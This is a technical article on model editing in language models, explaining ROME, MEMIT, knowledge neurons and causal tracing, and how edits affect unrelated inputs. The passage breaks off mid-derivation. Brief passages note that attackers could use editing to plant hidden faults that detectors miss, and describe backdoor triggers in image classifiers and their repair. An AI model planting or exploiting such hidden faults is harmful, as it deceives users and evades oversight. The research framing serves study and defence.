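# Model editing as an alternative to retraining, and its cost to performance on clean inputs

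## What is model editing, and how does it differ from retraining?

Model editing corrects a trained neural network by directly changing a few of its weights, to change one fact or behaviour and leave everything else as it was. Researchers developed it as an alternative to retraining that takes less computation, and they usually call it knowledge editing when the target is a fact. Most of the work since 2021 concerns large language models, though part of the technique comes from image models. The main difficulty in both is that a network uses the same weights for many inputs, so a change meant for one input can alter the output for others.

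A language model whose training text ends in 2020 completes "The president of the USA is" with "Donald Trump", an answer that went out of date in January 2021. In a database, someone could correct the relevant row, but a language model has no such row. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) describes a model's knowledge as scattered over many parameters and components, in a form that people cannot easily read.

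### What there is to change

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the error, working out how the error changes with each weight (the gradient), and shifting all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. GPT-J, a common test model in editing research, has six billion weights.

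A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token; to produce text, the software picks one, appends it and runs the calculation again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which means a stack of similar blocks. Each token position carries a vector, called the hidden state, and each block adds two things to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, number every layer and position in their equations; for one block and one position, with the numbering left out, the step is

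$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + a + m, \qquad \text{where } m = W_{proj}\,k \ \text{ and } \ k = \sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(h_{\text{old}} + a)\big).$$

The term $a$ is the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. The term $m$ is the output of the MLP layer, which processes each position separately. The MLP layer rescales the vector ($\gamma$), multiplies it by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function ($\sigma$) and multiplies the result by a second matrix, $W_{proj}$. Most factual edits change $W_{proj}$ in one or a few blocks.

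Model editing researchers represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (president of the USA, is, Donald Trump). An edit could replace the object with Joe Biden. Editing is harder than it looks, partly because people can ask about the same triple in many different ways.

### Four ways to correct the answer

Retraining is the most thorough remedy. The maintainer adds text from 2021 to the training data and trains a network again, from scratch or on a large share of that data, which changes every weight. This requires the original data and enough computing power. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, list limited access to the data, computing cost and the constraints of deployed systems as reasons why retraining may be impractical, and De Cao and colleagues remark that few groups could reproduce the training of a large language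 model. Retraining may also change unrelated answers, so even if the new network is as good as the old one or better, it has to be tested again from the start. Adding data is also an indirect way to make a particular change, because models pick up unintended rules even from carefully curated data, as Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) point out in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*.

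Fine-tuning starts from the trained weights and takes further gradient steps on new examples, perhaps a few dozen sentences about the new president. It can adjust all the weights or only a single layer. It takes far less compute than retraining, though it can still take a lot for large models. Plain fine-tuning doesn't penalize changes to other answers, such as the one about the British prime minister. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) warns that the model may overfit the new examples and lose valuable old knowledge. De Cao and colleagues argue that forbidding large changes to the weights is not a reliable safeguard, because networks are highly nonlinear and a minimal change in the weights can still produce completely different outputs on many inputs. Their own method constrains the outputs instead.

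Model editing, in the sense used here, changes weights, as retraining does, but the procedure explicitly accounts for the effect on other inputs. The maintainer supplies one fact, and an algorithm computes a change to a small part of the network that should produce the new answer while altering other outputs as little as possible. The line between editing and fine-tuning is not sharp, and Wang and colleagues count some constrained forms of fine-tuning as editing methods.

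Editing a model takes far less time than retraining it, which can take months, but editing is not always faster than fine-tuning. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) timed ten edits on GPT-J. Fine-tuning one layer took 36 seconds. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, took 147 seconds, while MEND, in which a second network predicts the weight change, took half a second. These times exclude preparation, which a maintainer does once per model and can reuse for many edits. ROME needs statistics about the layer's usual inputs, which can take hours to days to collect, and training MEND's second network took over seven hours. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) imagine deployed models that can be corrected in minutes for as long as they run, but they see the loss of mathematical and coding ability in edited models as the obstacle.

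The fourth option leaves the weights alone and supplies the fact at run time. The simplest version is a lookup table that overrides the model's output on listed inputs. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) reject this approach in *Editable Neural Networks* because the table misses paraphrases of those inputs. Better versions keep a store of new facts and search it for each question. Some put the retrieved facts in the prompt, before the question. Another, SERAC, uses a small classifier to decide whether a question falls under a stored edit. If it does, a second model answers. Otherwise, the original model does.

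This route leaves the original network intact, and its prompt-based form needs no training data beyond the facts themselves. However, it requires extra computation on every query, and the old fact remains in the weights, which matters if the aim was to remove it. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) also objects that added modules keep a model from running on standard serving software, whereas a model with edited weights has the same shape as before. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) still argues for supplying facts at run time instead of editing weights. Survey writers often call both approaches "model editing", but the distinction matters because only a change to the weights can damage the network itself, although text added to a prompt can also sway answers to unrelated questions.

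### Where the idea came from

Sinitsin and colleagues wrote one of two 2020 papers that set the pattern for model editing. They wanted to quickly correct single mistakes in systems where one error can do serious harm, such as a self-driving car that misclassifies an image. They trained the network from the start so that a few later gradient steps could fix one input without disturbing the rest. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary classifier had an error rate of 6.3%. Forcing a new label onto one image by plain gradient descent changed the error rate over the whole test set by 3.8 percentage points on average. A better choice of optimizer reduced this change to 1.77 points, and the special training reduced it to 0.86. However, the special training was about two and a half times slower, and De Cao and colleagues later objected that it was unreasonable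 to require it for a language model that someone else had already trained.

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) edited trained networks that generated pictures of churches and horses. By altering the weights of one layer, they could replace the tops of towers with trees in every picture the model produced. Each edit needed a handful of examples and took about eight seconds. They treated the layer as a memory that maps one vector to another, and added the new mapping while disturbing the others as little as possible. Santurkar and colleagues extended the technique to image classifiers, and Meng and colleagues extended it to facts in language models.

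Model editing appeals to people concerned with AI safety because it could quickly repair a known fault. Developers use alignment training to make a model behave as they intend, but they cannot repeat it every week. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) argues that the gaps between these updates widen as models grow, and that editing could remove a specific piece of unsafe knowledge in the meantime, orders of magnitude faster. It presents editing as a complement to alignment training, and notes that an attacker could use the same tools to plant a hidden fault that the usual detectors miss. The safety case for editing depends on the edit leaving other behaviour alone, because a repair could otherwise introduce a new fault that nobody thought to test for.

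### The goal, and four measures of it

Yao and colleagues state the goal in a form that later surveys repeat, among them Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs*. Let $f_\theta$ be the old model with weights $\theta$, let $x_e$ be the prompt to edit and $y_e$ the new answer. The edited model $f_{\theta_e}$ should satisfy

$$\begin{aligned} \text{for every } x \text{ in } I: &\quad f_{\theta_e}(x) = y_e, \\ \text{for every } x \text{ in } O: &\quad f_{\theta_e}(x) = f_\theta(x). \end{aligned}$$

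The set $I$ is the scope of the edit, which contains the prompt itself and other ways of putting the same question. The set $O$ contains inputs unrelated to it. The second line requires the edited model to behave as the old one did on $O$, whether or not the old model was correct. If the old model gave a wrong capital for Australia, a perfect edit about the American president leaves that error in place. De Cao and colleagues defend this requirement on practical grounds. A company may have tested and analysed its model's predictions extensively, and may rely on the probabilities as well as the answers, so any change outside the scope causes it problems even when the average score doesn't fall.

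Nobody can check the formula on every possible input, so researchers sample. Three of the four usual measures have the same form, the share of test questions for which the edited model's most probable answer is the wanted one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\; \mathbb{1}\left\{\operatorname{argmax}_{y'} f_{\theta_e}(y' \mid x) = y\right\}.$$

For reliability (or efficacy), $S$ contains the edited prompts themselves. For generalization it contains paraphrases, and for portability it contains questions whose answers follow from the new fact. Locality (or specificity) compares two models instead, as the share of sampled unrelated prompts for which $f_{\theta_e}(x) = f_\theta(x)$. With the president as the example, following Wang and colleagues:

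| Measure | Question to the edited model | Answer that counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Who is the president of the USA? | Joe Biden |
| Generalization | Who is the head of the American government? | Joe Biden |
| Locality | Who is the prime minister of the UK? | Whatever the old model answered |
| Portability | Which party does the president of the USA belong to? | The Democratic Party |

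Portability was introduced later than the other measures, and it covers questions that the formula leaves out. The question about the party is not a paraphrase of the edit, but it is not really unrelated either, so it doesn't fit comfortably in $I$ or $O$. Yao and colleagues test three kinds of such questions, which give the subject another name, reverse the relation ("What office does Joe Biden hold?") or need a further step of reasoning, like the party question. For the last kind, they kept only questions where the model already had the linking fact, so that they wouldn't count an edit as failed just because the model didn't know Biden's party. GPT-J answered about half of these correctly after edits with ROME or its successor MEMIT. Reversal is a known weakness. Meng and colleagues say that their own method edits a fact in only one direction, so changing it in both directions takes two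 edits.

High scores on these measures do not show that the model has learned the fact in any useful sense. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that edits tend to work as shortcuts that push the output towards the new answer, and proposes tests with negated questions and fact-checking to detect these shortcuts.

### One edit or many

In the standard test, researchers make one edit, measure the result, undo the edit and go on to the next. A maintainer would instead keep earlier edits while adding new ones, and would sometimes have to edit the same fact again. For example, the answer to "Who is the US president?" changed from Donald Trump to Joe Biden in 2021 and back to Trump in 2025, and thousands of other facts changed in between.

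Batch editing makes many edits in one joint update of the weights. Sequential editing, also called lifelong editing, makes them one after another on the same model and keeps them all. A batch method can solve for all the facts together, whereas each sequential edit starts from weights that earlier edits have altered and must preserve those edits as well as the rest of the model's behavior. ROME handles one fact at a time, so it can make many edits only in sequence. MEMIT solves for many at once, and Kwon and colleagues have tested batches of 20,000 edits with AlphaEdit, a more recent method. A maintainer can also combine the two modes by applying one batch after another. A locality score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many edits came before it and in which mode they were made.

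### ZsRE and CounterFact

Two collections of facts supply much of the evidence. ZsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, is a set of questions and answers originally made for another purpose. Editing researchers use its questions as prompts and paraphrase them by machine-translating them into another language and back. To test locality, they commonly use questions from a separate collection, Natural Questions. A sample record in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), which introduced MEND, has a locality question whose answer is *EastEnders*, a British television serial. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 records, each with one fact, one paraphrase and one unrelated fact.

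Meng and colleagues also built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records whose edits are deliberately false. One changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. They used false statements because earlier tests often asked for answers to which the model already assigned a high probability, which made editing look easier than it was. A false statement starts with a low probability, so a success must come from the edit. They count an edit as successful if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one, even if it isn't the model's top answer.

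CounterFact tests more strictly for side effects. Each record includes ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the original object is true. After the edit to Curie, the model should still place other physicists in physics, and those are the answers a clumsy edit is most likely to change. A good score on CounterFact shows that a method can overwrite an association without changing the answers for neighbouring subjects. Each successful edit makes the model less accurate, because it replaces a true fact with a false one, so the score is not evidence of improved accuracy.

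### Two senses of "clean input"

A clean input is one that the edit should not affect, but the phrase has different meanings in the two bodies of research. For a language model, it means a prompt unrelated to the edited fact, such as the question about the British prime minister, an arithmetic problem, a passage to summarize or a request for computer code.

For an image classifier under repair, a clean input is a picture without the corruption that causes the fault. Suppose an attacker slips doctored pictures into the training data so that a small mark (the trigger) makes the classifier call anything an aeroplane. Researchers call this a backdoor. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) reports an experiment of this kind on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 89% on pictures without the trigger (the clean accuracy) and 37% on pictures with it. Switching off 25 components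 of the network, about 1% of them, raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger to 84% and changed clean accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

A clean picture can be the same photograph of a dog without the mark, so it is much closer to the edited case than an unrelated prompt is to an edited fact. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) work with pairs of corrupted and cleansed samples, and observe that the network already responds correctly to the cleansed one. The repair only has to redirect the corrupted input to that existing response, whereas an edit that adds a new fact has to create the association. Repair might therefore reduce performance on clean inputs less, and their theoretical argument suggests this too, assuming the network saw both kinds of sample in training.

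Locality and clean accuracy also measure different things. Locality counts answers that stay the same after an edit, while clean accuracy is the share of answers that are right across a test set. If a repair makes a classifier worse at recognising cats and equally better at recognising lorries, clean accuracy does not change, a possibility that Song and colleagues work out in detail. A count of changed answers would reflect both changes.

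## How can a single fact be rewritten in a model's weights?

Rewriting a fact requires choosing which weights to change and what to change them to. The best-known method for doing this is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022. ROME changes one matrix in one MLP layer. The formula for the change also gives the exact difference in the matrix's output for every other input, so ROME is a good starting point for studying side effects. Several later methods build on it.

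### An earlier approach: knowledge neurons

A year before ROME, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for single neurons that express a fact. A neuron here is one entry of the vector $k$ inside an MLP layer. Each neuron has a column in the matrix $W_{proj}$, which is added to the layer's output in proportion to the neuron's activity. They tested BERT, a small model that fills in blanks, on prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __".

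To score neuron $i$, they raised its activation in steps from zero to its usual value $\bar{w}_i$ and added up how strongly the probability $P$ of the correct answer responded along the way:

$$\text{Attr}(w_i) = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha.$$

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons that scored highly across many phrasings of the same fact, about four per fact. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. The edit subtracted the old answer's word vector from each neuron's column and added eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the model's top prediction in only 34% of cases. The same operation on random neurons never succeeded, so the selected neurons clearly had something to do with the fact.

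### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked for layers instead of neurons, and used a procedure called causal tracing to find them. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", it takes three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens at the input, so the model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about.
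3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one recorded hidden state, at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the calculation continue from there.

The effect of a hidden state is the probability of the correct answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. In one trace from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring a state brings back much of that probability, the state must carry information about the answer.

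Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, could already complete. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half the loss. This effect in the middle layers, well before the end of the prompt, was a new finding. States near the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to produce the answer there.

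They then tested which part of the block was responsible. Restoring the output of one MLP layer or one attention layer did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Next, they held the MLP outputs at their corrupted values while restoring hidden states. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring states in higher layers helped about as much as before. Holding attention outputs at their corrupted values had no similar effect.

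From this they proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall properties of the subject when processing its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact, so editing just one of them would be enough. Some facts departed from the average pattern. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered.

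### A key for the subject and a value for the fact

ROME treats the matrix $W_{proj}$, written $W$ below, as a memory. Its input vector $k$ is the key, and its output vector $Wk$ is the value. Roughly, the key identifies the subject and the value carries the information the model retrieves about it. If the columns of a matrix $K$ are all the keys the layer has to handle, and the columns of $V$ are the matching values, then training has found a $W$ for which $WK \approx V$. The match can only be approximate, because there are far more keys than dimensions.

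To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, the method needs a key for the Space Needle, a value that leads the model to answer "Paris", and a new matrix that maps the key to the value.

The key depends on the words before the subject, so ROME runs the subject through the model after several short random texts $x_j$ and averages the results:

$$k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s),$$

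where $k(x_j + s)$ is the key at the last token of the subject $s$. Meng and colleagues used twenty such texts, half of them five tokens long and half ten. When they left the texts out, the overall score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

The value comes from a search. Let $P_z$ stand for the model's probabilities when a trial vector $z$ replaces the MLP output at the subject's last token. ROME looks for the $z$ that minimizes

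$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left[o_* \mid x_j + p\right] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,] \,\big\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\big).$$

The first term is small when the model gives the new object $o_*$ ("Paris") a high probability after the prompt $p$. The second compares the model's predictions for a different prompt $p'$, "Space Needle is a", before and after the substitution. $D_{KL}$ measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, so this term penalizes vectors that make the model describe the Space Needle as something other than a tower. The search adjusts only $z$ and takes at most twenty gradient steps. The resulting vector is the new value, $v_*$, and no weights have changed yet.

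### Solving for the new matrix

The new matrix $W'$ should map $k$ exactly to $v_*$ and otherwise reproduce the old memories as closely as possible. As a least-squares problem with one constraint, this is

$$\text{minimize } \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k = v_*.$$

The derivation assumes that the old matrix was already the best fit without the constraint. At the best fit the derivative of the squared error is zero, which gives

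$$WKK^T = VK^T.$$

For the problem with the constraint, introduce a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ and look for a stationary point of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|W'K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^T(W'k - v_*).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero gives

$$W'KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k^T.$$

Subtract the first equation from the second, and the unknown $V$ disappears. Write $C = KK^T$ for the key covariance, which is symmetric, and assume it has an inverse. Then

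$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^T.$$

The constraint fixes $\Lambda$. Multiplying both sides by $k$ gives $v_* = Wk + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^T k$, and solving for $\Lambda$ produces the ROME update:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{(C^{-1}k)^T k}.$$

The change is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a rank-one update. This form follows from having a single constraint. The numerator contains the gap between the new value and the old one, and the denominator is a scalar that scales the change so that $k$ maps exactly to $v_*$. The published code mixed averaged and unaveraged keys in this formula. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) connects this fault to near-zero denominators and very large updates.

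The formula requires $C$ but not $V$ or the training data. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys recorded while the model processed Wikipedia text. $C$ can be either a sum over keys or an average, because it appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so its overall scale cancels.

One weak point is the assumption that $W$ was already a least-squares optimum, since the network wasn't trained to solve that problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a justification that doesn't need this assumption. Suppose the layer's inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $C$. Then, whatever $W$ was, ROME's update adds the least total variance to the layer's output of all rank-one changes that send $k$ to $v_*$. It therefore changes the layer's output on ordinary text the least, on average, of any such change.

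### What the update does to every other input

The new matrix applies to every token of every text the model reads. Let $q$ be the key of some other token. Before the edit the layer's output was $Wq$, and afterwards it is $W'q$. The difference is

$$W'q - Wq = (v_* - Wk)\,\cdot\,\frac{(C^{-1}k)^T q}{(C^{-1}k)^T k}.$$

This is the basic formula for side effects. The first factor is the vector from the old value to the new one, which is the same for every $q$. The second factor is a scalar that depends on $q$. So the edit moves every output parallel to the vector from Seattle to Paris, and inputs differ only in how far and in which direction their outputs move. The scalar is 1 for the edited key. If a key's scalar is 0.3, its output moves 30% as far, and an output stays unchanged only if the scalar is zero.

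A two-dimensional example shows what $C$ contributes. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad k = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Read as an average over ordinary text, this $C$ means that the first entry of a key has a mean square of 4 and the second a mean square of 1. The first direction is common and the second is rare. The old value is $Wk = (1, 1)$, so the gap is $v_* - Wk = (2, 0)$. Next, $C^{-1}k = (0.25, 1)$, and the denominator is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$. The update is

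$$\frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 1.6\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the update to $W$ and multiplying by $k$ gives $(3, 1)$, as required. For other keys, the update changes only the first coordinate of the output. For comparison, the last column shows the update with the identity matrix in place of $C$.

| Other key $q$ | Shift with $C$ | Shift without $C$ |
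|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$, the common direction | 0.4 | 1 |
| $(0, 1)$, the rare direction | 1.6 | 1 |
| $(4, -1)$ | 0 | 3 |

The update writes the new fact perfectly with or without $C$. Using $C$ makes the update depend mostly on the direction that ordinary text seldom uses. The mean squared shift over ordinary text is $0.4^2 \times 4 + 1.6^2 \times 1 = 3.2$ with $C$ and $1 \times 4 + 1 \times 1 = 5$ without it, but the rare key moves further with $C$. ROME therefore reduces the average shift partly by allowing larger shifts on unusual inputs, which a test that samples mostly ordinary text could miss.

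When $C$ is an average, the mean squared shift is $\|v_* - Wk\|^2 / (k^T C^{-1} k)$, so an edit disturbs the layer least when the new value is close to the old one and the subject's key is unusual. The same analysis applies to knowledge neurons. Adding a vector $u$ to the column of neuron $i$ shifts the output for $q$ by $u$ times $q_i$, so the edit affects every input that activates that neuron, and the size of the change is not adjusted for how common those inputs are.

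How large is the number for real subjects? Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, call it $p(k, q)$ and rewrite it as

$$p(k, q) = \frac{(C^{-1/2}k)^T(C^{-1/2}q)}{(C^{-1/2}k)^T(C^{-1/2}k)},$$

which is the overlap between two keys after a rescaling that makes all directions equally common. They computed it for every pair among 128 subjects from CounterFact, in eleven models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2 13B. Most values were close to zero, but there were non-zero values in every layer of every model, and a few were large. Within a model family, larger models tended to have values packed more tightly around zero.

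Some of the pairs with large values would also seem similar to a person, at least by name. In the first layer of GPT-J, the value for Vladimir Mayakovsky, the poet, and Vladimir Bukovsky, the dissident, was 1.00. By the formula, an edit in that layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also had a value of 1.00. ROME normally edits GPT-J at a later layer, and Hu and colleagues found overlaps there too, though the overlapping pairs may be different.

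The formula covers the output of one layer. Later blocks then process the shifted output, and a small shift may leave the most probable answer unchanged. A locality score counts only changed answers, so it can be perfect even when thousands of outputs have shifted slightly.

### How well ROME worked in 2022

Meng and colleagues tested single edits on CounterFact, using 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. In the first two columns of results, an edit succeeds if it makes the false answer more probable than the true one, while for neighbouring subjects the true answer must remain more probable.

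| Model and method | Reliability (%) | Generalization (%) | Neighbouring subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
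| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Almost every method could make the model repeat the new answer, but it was harder to make the edit hold for paraphrases without changing answers about neighbouring subjects. After plain fine-tuning, GPT-J gave the new answer to paraphrases but the wrong answer for about nine in ten neighbouring subjects. Limiting the size of the weight changes protected neighbouring subjects as well as ROME did on GPT-J, but the edit then failed on half the paraphrases. ROME did well on both, though it lowered the score for neighbouring subjects by 2.7 points on GPT-2 XL and 4.1 on GPT-J. This was a strong result at the time, but it was still a measurable loss from a single edit on the inputs most exposed to it.

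The same experiment on ZsRE would have shown little or no loss. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing with any of the methods, including those that did badly on CounterFact's neighbours. This is why CounterFact tests neighbours instead of randomly chosen facts.

They also had the edited models write freely. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that its surroundings include Loch Lomond, so the edit had affected a related conclusion that it didn't state. Another edit, which made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, led the model to describe the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The second term of the search for $v_*$ is meant to prevent this kind of drift, but here it didn't fully succeed. Fifteen volunteers compared texts about 50 facts from models edited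 with ROME and models edited with the limited form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they tended to find it less fluent, a loss that didn't show up in the automatic measures.

### Does it matter where the fact is stored?

Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every combination of layer and token, and found that edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers. Causal tracing had identified the same location, and they took the agreement as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. However, both results were averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, it should also predict the best layer to edit for each individual fact.

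Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J could complete, and it failed. They edited each fact at several different layers and measured success as the share of the possible gain that the edit achieved:

$$\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o_{\text{false}}) - P_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{false}})}.$$

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse for facts where tracing found more information. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing located many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT make their changes, but the edits still worked.

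Causal tracing added little to predictions of editing success even when there was plenty of variance left to explain. ROME's results alone could reflect a ceiling effect, because its average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. But they repeated the analysis with MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and with other tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those conditions the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. Tracing helped most in an artificial task they call Fact Forcing, which trains the model to give the correct answer when the subject is covered in noise. Although this task copies the conditions of causal tracing almost exactly, the choice of layer still predicted success far better than tracing did.

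Hase and colleagues don't dismiss tracing, which helped to show that the subject's last token matters. ROME does work better at that token than at others. In their view, tracing shows where information passes through the network, but not where an edit would work best. Each block adds to the hidden state, so an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. They leave open how this happens.

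*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* proposes a mechanism for rank-one edits. An MLP layer's key is much longer than its output. In GPT-2 Small, the key has 3,072 entries and the output has 768, so at least three quarters of the directions in key space have no effect on the output. Keys for different subjects can still differ along those directions. A rank-one update can connect one of these ignored differences to an output direction that later layers respond to, even if the layer never used that output direction for the fact before. The paper approximated ROME edits in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL by interventions along a single direction of the key. Removing the part of that direction that the original matrix ignores reduced the success score to below 0.001.

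They expect such a direction to exist in most MLP layers between the place where a model recalls a fact and the place where it uses it. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence that the layer stored the fact. "Rewriting" may also overstate what happens, since the edit may add a new route to the answer and leave the old one in place.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends localization but faults causal tracing as a way of doing it. It separates the parts of a network that look up a fact from those that later extract the answer. It finds that causal tracing selects a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights, and that edits there are less robust. On this view, the location of an edit matters, but testing only whether the model gives the new answer wouldn't show it.

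A more practical problem with tracing is that its result can depend on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", and at layers 12 and 20 for two other phrasings. These are only a few examples, but such disagreement is a problem for a method that edits a single layer. How closely tracing scores match editing success also differs between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The rank correlation between tracing scores and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in layers with low tracing scores.

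In practice, one good layer per model may be enough. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tried every layer to find the best one for each fact, then compared the results with those from the best single layer for the whole dataset. For GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, with a corrected version of ROME, the single layer reached 98.7% reliability, against 100% when the layer was chosen for each fact. The gap was wider on WikiBio, a set of biographies, at 82.6% against 89.0%, but the layer selected by causal tracing reached only 68.9% there.

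Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues also propose a shortcut. For each layer, they compute the gradients for the old and new answers, take their dot product, and add up the results over a sample of edits. They then edit the layer with the highest total. This was at least 30 times faster than trying every layer, and it usually beat causal tracing, although the average gain in overall score on GPT-2 XL was only about 2%. Causal tracing still beat choosing a layer at random.

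A layer that works well for writing a fact can be worse for protecting other facts. On ZsRE, using the layer chosen by the shortcut instead of a random one raised GPT-2 XL's reliability from 85.4% to 98.5% but lowered its locality from 97.0% to 95.4%. Reliability also rose on Gemma 3 12B, while locality fell from 79.9% to 77.4%. On Llama 2 7B, both scores rose slightly.

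## How do other methods edit many facts, or learn to edit?

ROME can only edit one fact at a time, and nothing in its formula protects earlier edits from later ones. An alternative is to solve for all the facts together.

### MEMIT: one update for thousands of facts

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, do this with MEMIT. It keeps ROME's picture of the matrix $W$ as a memory, with old keys in $K$ and old values in $V$. The keys and values for the new facts go into two more matrices, $K_1$ and $V_1$, with one column per fact. ROME fits the old memories as well as it can while satisfying the new one exactly. MEMIT treats old and new alike, as terms in one least-squares problem:

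$$\text{minimize } \|W'K - V\|^2 + \|W'K_1 - V_1\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W'(KK^T + K_1K_1^T) = VK^T + V_1K_1^T.$$

Now write $W' = W + \Delta$. As in ROME's derivation, assume that the old matrix was already the best fit to the old memories, so that $WKK^T = VK^T$. Those terms cancel, which leaves

$$\Delta\,(KK^T + K_1K_1^T) = (V_1 - WK_1)K_1^T.$$

Let $R = V_1 - WK_1$ be the gaps between the new values and the current ones, and estimate $KK^T$ by $\lambda C$, where $C$ is the average over keys from ordinary text. The update is then

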